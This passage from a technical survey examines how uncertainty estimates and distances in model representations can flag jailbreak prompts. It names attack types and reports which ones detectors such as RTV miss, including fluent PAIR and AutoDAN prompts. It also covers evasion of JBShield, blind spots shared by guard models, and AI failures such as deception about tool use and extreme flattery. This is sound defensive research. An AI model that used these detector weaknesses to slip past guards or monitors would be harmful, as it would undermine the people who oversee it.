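| OpenBookQA (same kind as training) | 16.1 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (similar questions) | 22.2 | 21.4 | 18.5 | 8.8 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 33.7 | 30.4 | 15.8 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 38.6 | 31.7 | 25.5 |
| Law | 35.2 | 34.2 | 32.7 | 24.7 |
| Health | 34.2 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 17.9 |

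Dropout made almost no difference, the ensemble of three adapters helped a little, and the Laplace approximation helped a lot. But every method was much worse calibrated on the four specialist subjects, where good uncertainty estimates matter most, than on familiar questions.

A well-calibrated model also isn't necessarily good at detecting unfamiliar text. If we assume that each model was overconfident throughout, we can estimate its average confidence by adding its calibration error to its accuracy. By this estimate, the ordinary adapter's confidence fell 22 points, from about 95% on familiar questions to 73% on law. With the Laplace approximation, it fell 23 points, from about 85% to 62%. On the other three specialist subjects, the drop was 5 or 6 points larger with the Laplace approximation. So the method made the model less confident about everything, but apparently only somewhat better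 at distinguishing unfamiliar questions from familiar ones.

Temperature scaling, which FJD also uses, shows even more clearly that calibration can improve without detection improving. On Winogrande, a set of questions with two possible answers, Yang and colleagues found that choosing a temperature on a validation set cut calibration error from 30.8 to 12.8 points. With only two answers, dividing the logits by a constant can't change which of two questions the model is more confident about, so a detector based on that confidence would have the same AUROC before and after scaling.

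#### Newer comparisons

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of adapter methods on newer models, the Qwen3 family, in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. Temperature scaling again performed well, and on OpenBookQA it was competitive with two recent Bayesian methods at every model size. The Bayesian methods had an advantage when the training set was small, but it disappeared as the set grew. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, whereas new attacks might fall outside what even a large training set covers.

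Samplawski and colleagues also criticise the usual tests on unfamiliar text. Fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, because the base model could already answer most of the questions. Questions that are new to an adapter may be familiar to the base model. A role-play jailbreak that is absent from a guard's fine-tuning data may also be familiar to the guard's base model.

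In a harder test with heavy noise added to medical images, a model with an ordinary adapter stayed confident in its wrong answers, while most of the Bayesian methods were much less certain. Temperature scaling also did well. This is some of the better evidence for Bayesian adapters on out-of-distribution inputs, but the noisy images are more like jailbreak prompts with gibberish suffixes than jailbreak prompts written as fluent stories.

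Samplawski and colleagues were less impressed with the Laplace approximation than Yang and colleagues. They found that its results were inconsistent across datasets and that its memory use was a serious obstacle with larger models. They measured memory use when the finished model answers questions, whereas Yang and colleagues measured it during fine-tuning and found that the method added 1% to 5%. The ensembles and most of the other Bayesian methods were much slower because they had to run the whole model ten times for each question.

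Newer methods continue to improve calibration. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting calibration error by up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the usual training resources.

Liu and colleagues measured how well entropy detects wrong answers rather than unfamiliar prompts. They gave Llama 2 7B a set of school mathematics problems, sampled ten answers to each and computed the entropy over the final answers. Adding noise raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.716 to 0.761. The entropy caused by noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy caused by ordinary sampling, so the two only partly overlapped. But a jailbroken answer may be correct, so success at detecting wrong answers doesn't tell us much about detecting jailbreaks.

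### Confidence far from the training data

Generative models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of classifier has a related weakness, becoming almost completely confident on inputs far enough from its training data.

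The theorem covers ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function within each. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that extends forever, and from there the scores change at a constant rate. Unless two labels' scores change at the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the network's confidence approaches 100%.

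Temperature scaling doesn't help, because a gap that grows without limit still does so after we divide it by a constant. But Hein and colleagues also proved that networks which score inputs by their distance from training examples avoid this problem. Such a network gives every label nearly the same probability when an input is far from all the training examples.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, offer a remedy for classifiers with two labels. They replace the network's fixed weights with a bell curve over possible weights, and use a standard approximation for the average prediction:

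adjusted logit = average logit / √(1 + (π/8) × variance of the logit)

Far from the data, the average logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so their growth cancels out and the adjusted logit approaches a constant. In the table below, the average logit and its standard deviation are both half the distance.

| Distance | Average logit | Confidence with fixed weights | Confidence with the adjustment |
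|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 82% |
| 100 | 50 | over 99.99% | 83% |

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that this limit exists even if only the last layer's weights are given a Gaussian distribution, so the remedy takes little compute. The remedy also leaves every decision unchanged, because an input with a 50% probability stays at 50%.

The remedy stops confidence from reaching 100%, but doesn't necessarily make the network less confident as inputs move away from the data. In this example, confidence still rises with distance, so a detector that flagged low confidence would flag the input nearest the data first. Disagreement between the possible networks works better here, so the detector needs to measure the spread of their predictions and not just the average. At a distance of 100, about 84% of the networks would assign nearly 100% probability to one label and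 about 16% would assign nearly 100% to the other, which gives a mutual information of about 0.6 bits.

These theorems don't apply directly to jailbreak prompts. An attacker can't multiply a prompt by 100, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Hein and colleagues make a similar point about images, whose pixel values have limits. Most large language models also use smoother units than ReLU. The theorems do show that ordinary training doesn't force a classifier to become less certain on unfamiliar inputs, so a guard model might confidently label an unfamiliar attack "safe".

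### Disagreement shrinks as models grow

Kirsch describes "epistemic uncertainty collapse," a problem that could affect any detector based on disagreement. Suppose each of three guards averages many smaller networks, half of which output 0.95 and half 0.05. All three guards then output 0.5, so the mutual information between them is zero. The networks within each guard still disagree, but the formula now classifies that disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty.

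He demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), combining them into groups of different sizes and comparing the groups. As the groups grew, their disagreement about images of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for telling those images from familiar ones slowly fell.

Large networks may similarly average over different predictions internally, since each layer sums the outputs of many units. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, varying the width of the networks between ensembles. The wider networks were about as accurate, but disagreed less about both familiar and unfamiliar images. He recovered much of the lost disagreement by splitting one wide network into ten overlapping parts, which fits the idea that it had been averaging over different predictions. He notes that other explanations are possible.

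Detection can still work when disagreement shrinks. In the experiment on handwritten digits, AUROC rose slightly with width even as the mutual information fell. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can work with tiny scores if unfamiliar inputs still score higher than familiar ones. But a threshold chosen for a small ensemble would miss almost all unfamiliar inputs on a large one, and small differences are easier to lose in noise.

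Kirsch tested image classifiers and toy problems, not language models. If the effect extends to language models, adapter ensembles seem especially susceptible to it. Their members share billions of frozen parameters and differ in only a few million, so they have little room to disagree where the shared parameters largely determine the output.

### Does disagreement add anything to one model's doubt?

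An ensemble takes several times as much compute to run as one model, so the disagreement among its members should provide information that a single model's uncertainty does not. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on images with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet.

As expected, the ensembles' members disagreed more about out-of-distribution images. But when Abe and colleagues compared only images with the same average uncertainty across individual members, disagreement was nearly identical for familiar and out-of-distribution images. The remaining differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

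In principle, ensemble members can each make confident predictions and still contradict one another, as with the probabilities 0.98, 0.02 and 0.02. One model's entropy would not reveal this disagreement. The experiment suggests that such contradictions were no more common on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones for which individual members' predictions were equally uncertain. Abe and colleagues also found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's benefits.

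However, their out-of-distribution images differed fairly mildly from the training images. They showed the same kinds of object but came from a new source or had blur and other distortions added. A jailbreak prompt is deliberately misleading, so it might produce more contradictions, but confirming that would require running the same comparison on prompts.

### Tests on jailbreak prompts

A limited search found no study that reports how well the mutual information of an ensemble or Bayesian model separates jailbreak prompts from harmless ones.

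*LightDefense* (2025) is a defence against jailbreaks that estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It estimates the epistemic part by perturbing the input, for example by paraphrasing the prompt, adding dummy tokens, altering the system message or changing the temperature, and measuring how much the answers change. All the answers come from the same parameters, so the method measures how sensitive one model is to changes in wording and settings, rather than whether other models that fit the training data would respond differently.

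Results on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, give some reason to doubt that paraphrasing isolates a separate kind of uncertainty. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that these models' answers vary less to begin with, and that methods such as paraphrasing rarely do measurably better than asking the same question again. It proposes rewording harmless questions in the style of a jailbreak to restore the suppressed uncertainty. If jailbreak wording makes a model less certain even about harmless questions, a detector based on uncertainty would flag the wording whether or not the request was harmful.

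#### BAGEL

The most relevant ensemble is BAGEL, which Hassan, Khan and colleagues built from nine small guard models (*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, 2026). Each model is a copy of Meta's 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned on a different dataset of malicious and harmless prompts. For each prompt, BAGEL picks five of the nine models at random, adjusts their scores so that 0.5 is the right cut-off for each, and flags the prompt if the average adjusted score is above 0.5.

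So BAGEL's decision rule doesn't use disagreement at all. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same effect as 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05.

BAGEL had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.757 on five datasets that none of its members had trained on. Flagging every prompt would have scored higher, at 0.886, because roughly 80% of the test prompts were malicious. BAGEL missed 34% of the malicious prompts and flagged 31% of the harmless ones.

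The second figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary traffic, since at least 19% of the harmless prompts were designed to look like jailbreaks. Even so, ShieldGemma, a single guard model from Google, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on malicious and harmless prompts) of 0.751, compared with 0.675 for BAGEL. ShieldGemma is nearly five times larger, however. The malicious prompts also included plain harmful requests and prompt injections, so none of these figures describes jailbreaks alone.

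Averaging all nine guards in the ensemble raised F1 only a little, from 0.710 with one random guard to 0.764. Training on the relevant attacks helped much more. Hassan and colleagues added a tenth guard trained on WildJailbreak and a small program that chose which guard to use. When the program chose a single guard, F1 on separate prompts from WildJailbreak rose from 0.70 to 0.92.

Disagreement would be easy to calculate from BAGEL's scores, and it might catch some attacks that the average misses because only one of the five selected members flags them. But members may also disagree because they were trained on different datasets. A guard trained on role-play attacks and another trained on prompt injections could disagree about an ordinary role-play attack of a kind common in the first guard's training data. Mutual information would then be high even though the prompt was not new to the ensemble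 as a whole. A false alarm by one member would produce the same pattern.

#### Shared blind spots

All nine members also start from Prompt Guard 2 and inherit its mistakes, so they are likely to miss some of the same attacks even if an attacker hasn't searched for prompts that fool all of them.

Using different kinds of defence may not solve this either. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) examined seven safeguards. They could not show that any pair failed more independently, or more often together, than two runs of the same attack on an undefended model.

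### What a fair test would need

The guards in the ensemble should share a design and a training set and differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Their disagreement would then reflect gaps in the training data instead of differences between specialities. The training set should include plain harmful requests and harmless prompts but no jailbreaks, so that the test shows whether disagreement can reveal a kind of attack the guards have never seen.

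The test prompts should include fluent jailbreaks as well as strange-looking ones, and, as in WildJailbreak, harmless requests that use the same wording tricks.

The comparison also needs alternatives to the ensemble, such as the entropy of a single guard, which takes less compute, and a larger guard that takes as much compute to run as the whole ensemble. The control used by Abe and colleagues would be valuable here. It would test whether the guards contradict each other more on jailbreaks than on harmless prompts when the individual guards are equally uncertain about both.

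AUROC would be a misleading way to score mutual information by itself. If every guard gives an attack a 0.98 probability of being harmful, the mutual information is zero because the guards agree, and the attack ranks alongside the most ordinary harmless prompts. An ensemble that recognised most attacks could therefore have an AUROC below 0.5 on this measure. A better approach is to flag attacks using the guards' average probability first, then count how many of the missed attacks disagreement would catch while flagging no more than, say, an extra 1% of harmless prompts. Disagreement would still miss attacks that every guard confidently labels safe, because any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most ordinary traffic.

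## Do jailbreak prompts lie far from ordinary prompts in a model's representations?

One way to tell whether a prompt is unfamiliar is to represent it as a point in space and measure how far it lies from a reference set of ordinary prompts. This is more direct than measuring disagreement between models.

A text encoder can turn a prompt into a point. It is a model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A typical encoder returns 1,024 numbers for any text, from a single word to a full page. "How long should I boil an egg?" and "egg boiling time" get vectors that are close together, while a question about mortgages gets one farther away.

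Another way to represent a prompt as a vector is to read a hidden state from the chat model itself, usually at the prompt's last token, because only that token's vector draws on the whole prompt. An encoder's vector mostly reflects the prompt's topic and style, while a hidden state may also reflect what the model is about to do, such as refuse.

### Mahalanobis distance

Plain distance treats every direction alike, but ordinary prompts vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

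distance = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the prompt's vector, μ is the reference set's average vector, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate's gap from the average by its standard deviation, then combines them as in Pythagoras's theorem.

Suppose each vector has two coordinates. In the reference set, both coordinates have a mean of 0, and the standard deviation is 10 for the first and 1 for the second.

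| Prompt's vector | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 0) | 12 | 1.2 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 5 |

The prompt at (0, 5) is closer to the centre in plain distance, but ordinary prompts almost never lie that far out in its direction. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation. If both coordinates had a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) would both be 1.4 from the centre in plain distance. Their Mahalanobis distances would be 1.0 and 4.5, because ordinary prompts with a high first coordinate nearly always have a high second one.

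The scaling in Mahalanobis distance can make a large difference with real text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Plain distance from the centre separated them with an AUROC of 0.73, while Mahalanobis distance achieved 0.94.

*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains that if we fit a Gaussian to the reference set, a vector's negative log-likelihood is half its squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Flagging distant prompts is therefore the same as flagging improbable ones under that Gaussian. Both methods have the same weakness, since they rate a vector at the centre as the most typical even though almost no samples fall there.

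#### Other scores

A single Gaussian can also have its centre in the wrong place. If half of a service's prompts are about code and half are about cooking, the average lies between the two groups, where there may be no prompts at all. A strange prompt that landed there would look perfectly normal. Several other scores avoid this problem:

- Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance to the closest reference prompts. A variant called the local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes both this and Mahalanobis distance at each layer of a model.
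- A Gaussian mixture fits several bell curves, perhaps one for code and one for cooking, and scores a prompt by its density under the whole mixture.
- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the reference set that leaves roughly a chosen share of it outside, such as 5%.

#### Far in one direction

Even a large change can be hard to detect in vectors with many dimensions. In a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, ordinary points lie about 32 standard deviations from the centre. Suppose a jailbreak technique moves a prompt by five standard deviations in a single direction. Its average squared distance from the centre rises from 1,024 to 1,049, so its distance rises only from about 32 to 32.4, which is well within the normal range.

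| What the detector measures | AUROC for the same attack |
|---|---|
| Distance in all 1,024 dimensions | 0.65 |
| Distance in 15 dimensions that include the right one | 0.98 |
| Position along the right direction only | over 0.999 |

These figures come from the Gaussian model, not from an experiment, but they show that a prompt's vector can contain a clear sign of an attack without being unusually far from the centre. A detector can learn which direction to check if it has examples of attacks; otherwise it has to measure every direction, or its designers have to guess which ones matter.

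### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues built a detector, T3, that learns only from safe prompts. They used about 40,000 of them as the reference set and represented every prompt with three text encoders.

For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to contain a fixed number of its nearest reference neighbours. The balls are small where reference prompts are crowded and large where they are sparse. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to contain the same number of its nearest neighbours among the other prompts *in the test*. It then computes four features:

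- precision: whether the new prompt falls inside at least one reference prompt's ball;
- density: how many of those balls it falls inside, scaled by the size of the reference set;
- recall: the share of reference prompts that fall inside the new prompt's ball;
- coverage: whether any reference prompt falls inside it.

Precision and recall here differ from the measures of detector accuracy with the same names. Four features from each of three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. Ganguly and colleagues fit either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to these numbers for safe prompts, and T3 flags a new prompt if its numbers are improbable.

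The table gives the better of T3's two versions on each benchmark, along with the AUROC of two standard scores that use one encoder:

| Benchmark | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR@95, as reported | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILL (study questions) | 0.98 | 4% | not given | not given |
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 16% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
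| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 59% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 59% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 78% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 81% | 0.23 | 0.45 |

On XSTest, the one-class SVM version did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.58. A guard model or commercial moderation service had a higher AUROC than T3 on four of these benchmarks: MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench, BeaverTails and XSTest.

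The FPR@95 column probably reports the share of attacks missed when the detector flags 5% of safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues define it in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts, but the HILL test had 250 safe prompts, so the rate should be a multiple of 0.4%. The reported 4.35% is not, but it matches 2 of the 46 attacks. Likewise, the AdvBench figure of 15.77% matches 82 of that benchmark's 520 requests. If this reading is right, T3 caught 84% of AdvBench, 55% of JailbreakBench and 41% of HarmBench at a 5% false alarm rate.

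#### Which of these are jailbreaks?

Most of the benchmarks, including AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and BeaverTails, consist of plain harmful requests, although Ganguly and colleagues present these results as a defence against jailbreaking. HarmBench is mainly a list of harmful behaviours that other researchers use to generate jailbreak prompts.

XSTest tests for needless refusals. It contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, along with unsafe ones for contrast. The paper's description of its datasets doesn't say which of these questions T3 was supposed to flag. If it was supposed to flag the safe ones, its AUROC may be low partly because it correctly treated them as safe.

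JailbreakBench has both a list of plain requests and a collection of jailbreak prompts, and again the description doesn't specify which of the two the test used. The reported rates are consistent with a set of 293 prompts. The list has only 100 harmful requests, so some of the prompts tested may be jailbreaks.

HILL is therefore the only row that clearly tests jailbreaks. This attack rewrites a harmful request as an innocent-sounding question from a student. An AUROC of 0.98 on such fluent prompts is impressive, but the experiment was small, with 46 attacks and a separate reference set of 1,250 prompts from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions. Even harmless prompts written in a student's voice may be rare in Dolly. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the harmful intent itself makes the prompts atypical, but they would need to test harmless questions in the same style to show this.

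In a larger test on WildGuardMix, which mixes plain and adversarial prompts, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the portion labelled by people. But this test treated every adversarial prompt as harmful, so flagging a harmless prompt that used jailbreak wording counted as correct.

#### Harmful prompts that look too normal

Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC below 0.5 on five of the six benchmarks with a reported result, so harmful prompts tended to lie *closer* to the centre of the reference set than safe prompts did. Most of the other standard out-of-distribution scores in the study also had AUROCs below 0.5 on several benchmarks.

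A likely reason is that the harmful requests are short, tidy English instructions, while the safe prompts come from broad collections that vary more in topic, length and format. Some safe prompts are therefore outliers, while a request for help with a burglary has the same form as thousands of requests for help with a cover letter. Similarly, the image models gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the animals and vehicles they were trained on.

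Reversing the score would not reliably solve the problem. It would raise the Mahalanobis AUROC on MaliciousInstruct from 0.22 to 0.78, but it would make the detector worse than guessing on six sets of toxic and hateful comments, where the unreversed AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.73.

#### The other prompts in the batch

T3 reaches 0.97 on AdvBench and the nearest-neighbour score reaches only 0.42, even though both rely on distances between encoder vectors. Two differences may help explain the gap. T3 combines three encoders, and its recall and coverage features depend on the other prompts in the test.

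A request's score could depend on which other requests are in the test. If a test includes 520 requests as similar to each other as AdvBench's, each one's nearest neighbours in the test will probably be other harmful requests. Its ball will then be small and may contain no safe reference prompts, which makes the request look atypical. If the same request arrived alone among ordinary traffic, its nearest neighbours would be farther away, so its ball would be larger and might well contain some reference prompts.

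Ganguly and colleagues measured the contribution of these features on four sets of toxic or unsafe text:

| Features | Reported FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Precision and density | 21% to 35% |
| Recall and coverage | 0.1% to 4% |
| All four | 0.1% to 2% |

So most of T3's accuracy comes from the features that depend on the other prompts in the batch. Testing it with a single attack in each batch of ordinary prompts would show how much of its accuracy remains in normal use.

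#### What the reference set contains

T3 can fail completely if the reference set also contains harmful material. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, a collection of answer pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. They used the preferred answers as the reference set and the rejected ones as the anomalies, and T3 and every other method scored about 0.5. The preferred answers include lists of profanities, and the two answers in a pair often differ by only a few words. But nearly all methods did extremely well when the reference set was mathematics problems and the anomalies were about subjects such as cooking.

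These results suggest that distance between encoder vectors measures topic and style well, but measures harm only where harm coincides with differences in topic or style. The paper also describes its reference set inconsistently. The main text lists three sources and states that the set includes no toxic examples, while the appendix adds HH-RLHF as a fourth.

### A fingerprint of refusal

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, apply Mahalanobis distance to far fewer numbers, which they take from the chat model itself. They call their method Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) and tested it on Llama 3 8B. It replaces JBShield, an earlier detector, which they had found could be evaded by an attacker who knew how it worked.

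RTV uses the model's refusal direction, which is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier research found that adding this direction to a model's hidden states makes it refuse even harmless requests. RTV computes the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a prompt's hidden states at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives a "fingerprint" of 15 numbers. Each number is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

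The reference set has two parts, 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful requests. RTV computes the Mahalanobis distance to each group and keeps the smaller one:

score = min(distance to harmless group, distance to harmful group)

The threshold is about 4.7. A prompt at a distance of 2 from the harmless group and 9 from the harmful group scores 2, the distance to the nearer group, and passes. A plain harmful request with the distances reversed also passes, which is reasonable because the model should refuse it anyway. A prompt at a distance of 7 from both groups scores 7 and is flagged. SENTRY used a similar idea but looked for a mismatch in the model's answer instead of its hidden states.

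Using only 15 numbers also makes the covariance matrix much easier to estimate. A matrix for 15 coordinates has 120 distinct entries, while one for Llama 3 8B's full hidden state, with 4,096 coordinates, has more than 8 million. But the sample can still be too small. When Derya and Sunar used only 10 prompts per group, the threshold rose to 11 and RTV missed a fifth of the attacks that had broken JBShield, whereas it caught all of them with 20 per group.

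#### Detection by type of attack

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 50 prompts from each of nine known attacks and used none of them to set it up. JBShield, in contrast, needs 30 examples of each kind of attack and assumes the defender knows which kind is coming.

| Attack | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoding (Base64) | 100% | 97% |
| Translation into Zulu | 100% | 99% |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 100% | 97% |
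| Indirect clues (Puzzler) | 100% | 99% |
| Template with an optimised suffix (SAA) | 100% | 100% |
| Human-written prompts found online (IJP) | 96% | 91% |
| Machine-made suffix (GCG) | 88% | 98% |
| Readable prompts evolved by a program (AutoDAN) | 72% | 97% |
| Natural prompts refined by a language model (PAIR) | 58% | 77% |

RTV does best on prompts in unusual forms and worst on fluent prompts written by a machine. Derya and Sunar attribute the result on PAIR to its prompts having representations close to those of harmless prompts. That fits the hypothesis that detectors of this type mainly catch mismatched generalization. But the human-written jailbreaks fit it less well, since they are also in ordinary language and RTV caught 48 out of 50. They are often long and elaborate, so they may differ from the reference prompts in ways that PAIR's prompts do not.

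RTV also caught all 164 of the prompts that Derya and Sunar had designed to break JBShield, with an AUROC of 0.99. At a stricter threshold that flags 1% of normal prompts, it caught 81% of those 164 prompts. These results are weaker evidence about unseen attacks, because Derya and Sunar designed the fingerprint after studying how the same prompts behaved at different layers.

RTV flagged 7 of 100 harmless test prompts and 3 of 100 plain harmful ones, close to the intended false alarm rate of 5%. But the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the same collection of short instructions that supplied the harmless half of the reference set. The test included no groups of harmless Zulu questions, harmless Base64 text or harmless role-play. RTV might flag all of these. If so, its perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 would reflect the language or encoding rather than the attack.

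#### Neighbours at every layer

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* also follows a prompt through the layers. Its detector, MTK, uses a fixed set of benign prompts and plain harmful requests as references. At each layer, it ranks these references by distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest benign ones. An outlier detector fitted only to benign prompts then checks whether the whole sequence of ranks is unusual.

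Ranks have an advantage over distances because they don't depend on how spread out the vectors are at a particular layer. On Llama 2 7B, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 across ten attacks. When it caught 95% of jailbreaks, it flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. This is better evidence than T3 or RTV offers that a distance-based detector can respond to more than dangerous words, although these harmless prompts didn't use jailbreak techniques.

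The two studies of layers found that the representations of jailbreak prompts moved in opposite directions. In the MTK experiments, they started near harmful requests and moved towards benign prompts in later layers. Derya and Sunar found that their attack prompts were between the two groups at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful group by layer 32. The models, attacks and measurements all differ, so both findings could be correct. But a rule based on one direction of movement may not work for another model or attack.

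### Does the model's answer help?

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) scores the prompt and the answer together, because harmful intent is harder to disguise in an answer than in a jailbreak prompt.

To build a detector for a label such as "harmful or illegal", Tint has Llama 3 write 200 prompts that match the label and 200 that don't, then answer all of them. An encoder turns each prompt and each answer into a vector, and PROOD joins the two vectors end to end. It fits one Gaussian to the harmful pairs and another to the harmless pairs, and compares them:

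score = log p(pair under the harmful Gaussian) − log p(pair under the harmless Gaussian)

This is a likelihood ratio with an explicit model of the anomalies. PROOD needs no real jailbreak prompts, but it assumes that a jailbreak will look more like a made-up harmful request than like a harmless one. A pair far from both groups could get a high or a low score.

Tint had to simplify the covariance matrix, which would otherwise have had more than 8 million entries. PROOD keeps the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and answer, and sets the other entries to zero. A version with the full matrix had an F1 score of zero on all three benchmarks, while PROOD scored between 0.93 and 0.99.

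On AdvBench, PROOD's F1 was 0.934, compared with 0.871 for COOD, a similar detector that uses only the prompt. PROOD adds the answer and switches to Gaussians. Tint also tried COOD's scoring function on pairs of prompts and answers, which gave an F1 of 0.922. Adding the answer therefore seems to account for about five of the six points gained, and switching to Gaussians for about one.

However, two figures in this comparison cannot both be right. Tint reports that COOD had an FPR@95 of 7.8% and an AUROC of 0.82 on AdvBench, but a detector that catches 95% of attacks while flagging 7.8% of normal prompts must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922, or about 0.88.

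#### Harmful answers or refusals?

The answer may also improve PROOD's results by showing whether Llama 3 refused. Llama 3's safety training makes it refuse many harmful requests, so many of the answers in PROOD's harmful group are probably refusals. Detecting refusals would catch plain harmful requests and failed attacks, but a successful jailbreak produces an answer that isn't a refusal, and its vector might be closer to the harmless group.

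Tint's results can't rule this out, because they don't separate attacks that succeeded from those that failed. It's also unclear how many jailbreaks the AdvBench test contained. Tint describes the test prompts as requests disguised with junk text, but AdvBench itself contains only plain requests. If the test added junk text, it covered gibberish attacks but not fluent ones.

PROOD also decides within the first 20 tokens of the answer and passes anything still undecided by then. This saves computation, but 20 tokens may be too few to show that the answer is harmful.

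### Detectors that use known attacks

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, measured how long it takes for an answer to look harmful. They used 8,000 benign instructions and 10,000 plain malicious ones to define two regions in a model's hidden states. They deliberately left harmful answers out of the reference, because many models refuse to produce them. At each token of an answer, they computed:

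risk = distance to the benign region − distance to the malicious region

Both distances are versions of Mahalanobis distance. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the model's hidden states often overlapped with the benign region, but they moved towards the malicious region as the model wrote its answer. On Vicuna 7B this happened almost immediately, but on Llama 2 7B it took more than 37 tokens. A detector that stops after 20 tokens, as PROOD does, might therefore miss some jailbreaks on a model like Llama 2.

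TrajGuard uses this finding as a defence. It averages the risk over the last eight tokens and eight layers, then smooths the result over time. If the smoothed risk stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and asks a language model whether the prompt and the text so far are safe. If the model judges them safe, TrajGuard resets the risk score and the answer continues.

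The defence stopped an average of 95% of attacks across 12 attack types and four models, with a false positive rate below 1.5%, and added about 5 milliseconds per token. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how well distance works without the judge. The 95% also seems to include attacks that the model would have refused anyway, since the researchers measured success by how often an attack produced a harmful answer.

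Unlike T3, RTV and PROOD, TrajGuard also uses known attacks. Liu and colleagues chose its eight layers by measuring where the hidden states of jailbreak examples lay most firmly inside the malicious region. This relies less on known attacks than training a classifier on them would, but a new kind of attack might show up more clearly at other layers.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) train a classifier on labelled jailbreak and benign prompts. They stack the internal representations of many prompts into a three-dimensional array, break it down into a small number of patterns, and use the strength of each pattern in a prompt as the classifier's input. In their plot of these features, jailbreak and benign prompts form clearly separate clusters.

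Such clusters don't show that jailbreak prompts are far from ordinary ones. In the 1,024-dimensional example, a classifier using the right direction could separate attacks from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, even though the attacks' overall distance from the centre looked normal. A classifier can learn that direction from labelled examples, but only for the kinds of attack in its training set.

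### Adding distance to a guard model

Distance can be useful even if it doesn't work by itself, since a service could combine it with a guard model and flag a prompt if either one detects a problem. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception about tool use and extreme flattery. They trained their own guard models on data that excluded all seven, so that the failures would be new to the guards. The detectors could examine the answer as well as the prompt.

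They tried several measures of unfamiliarity, including disagreement within an ensemble. In the combination they highlight, adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to the guard raised average recall from 39% to 45% at a low false positive rate. That gain was larger than the one from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but the system still missed more than half of the failures on average. The averages cover all seven kinds of failure, so the gain on jailbreaks alone may be larger or smaller.

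## Can a detector tell that an attack is of a new kind?

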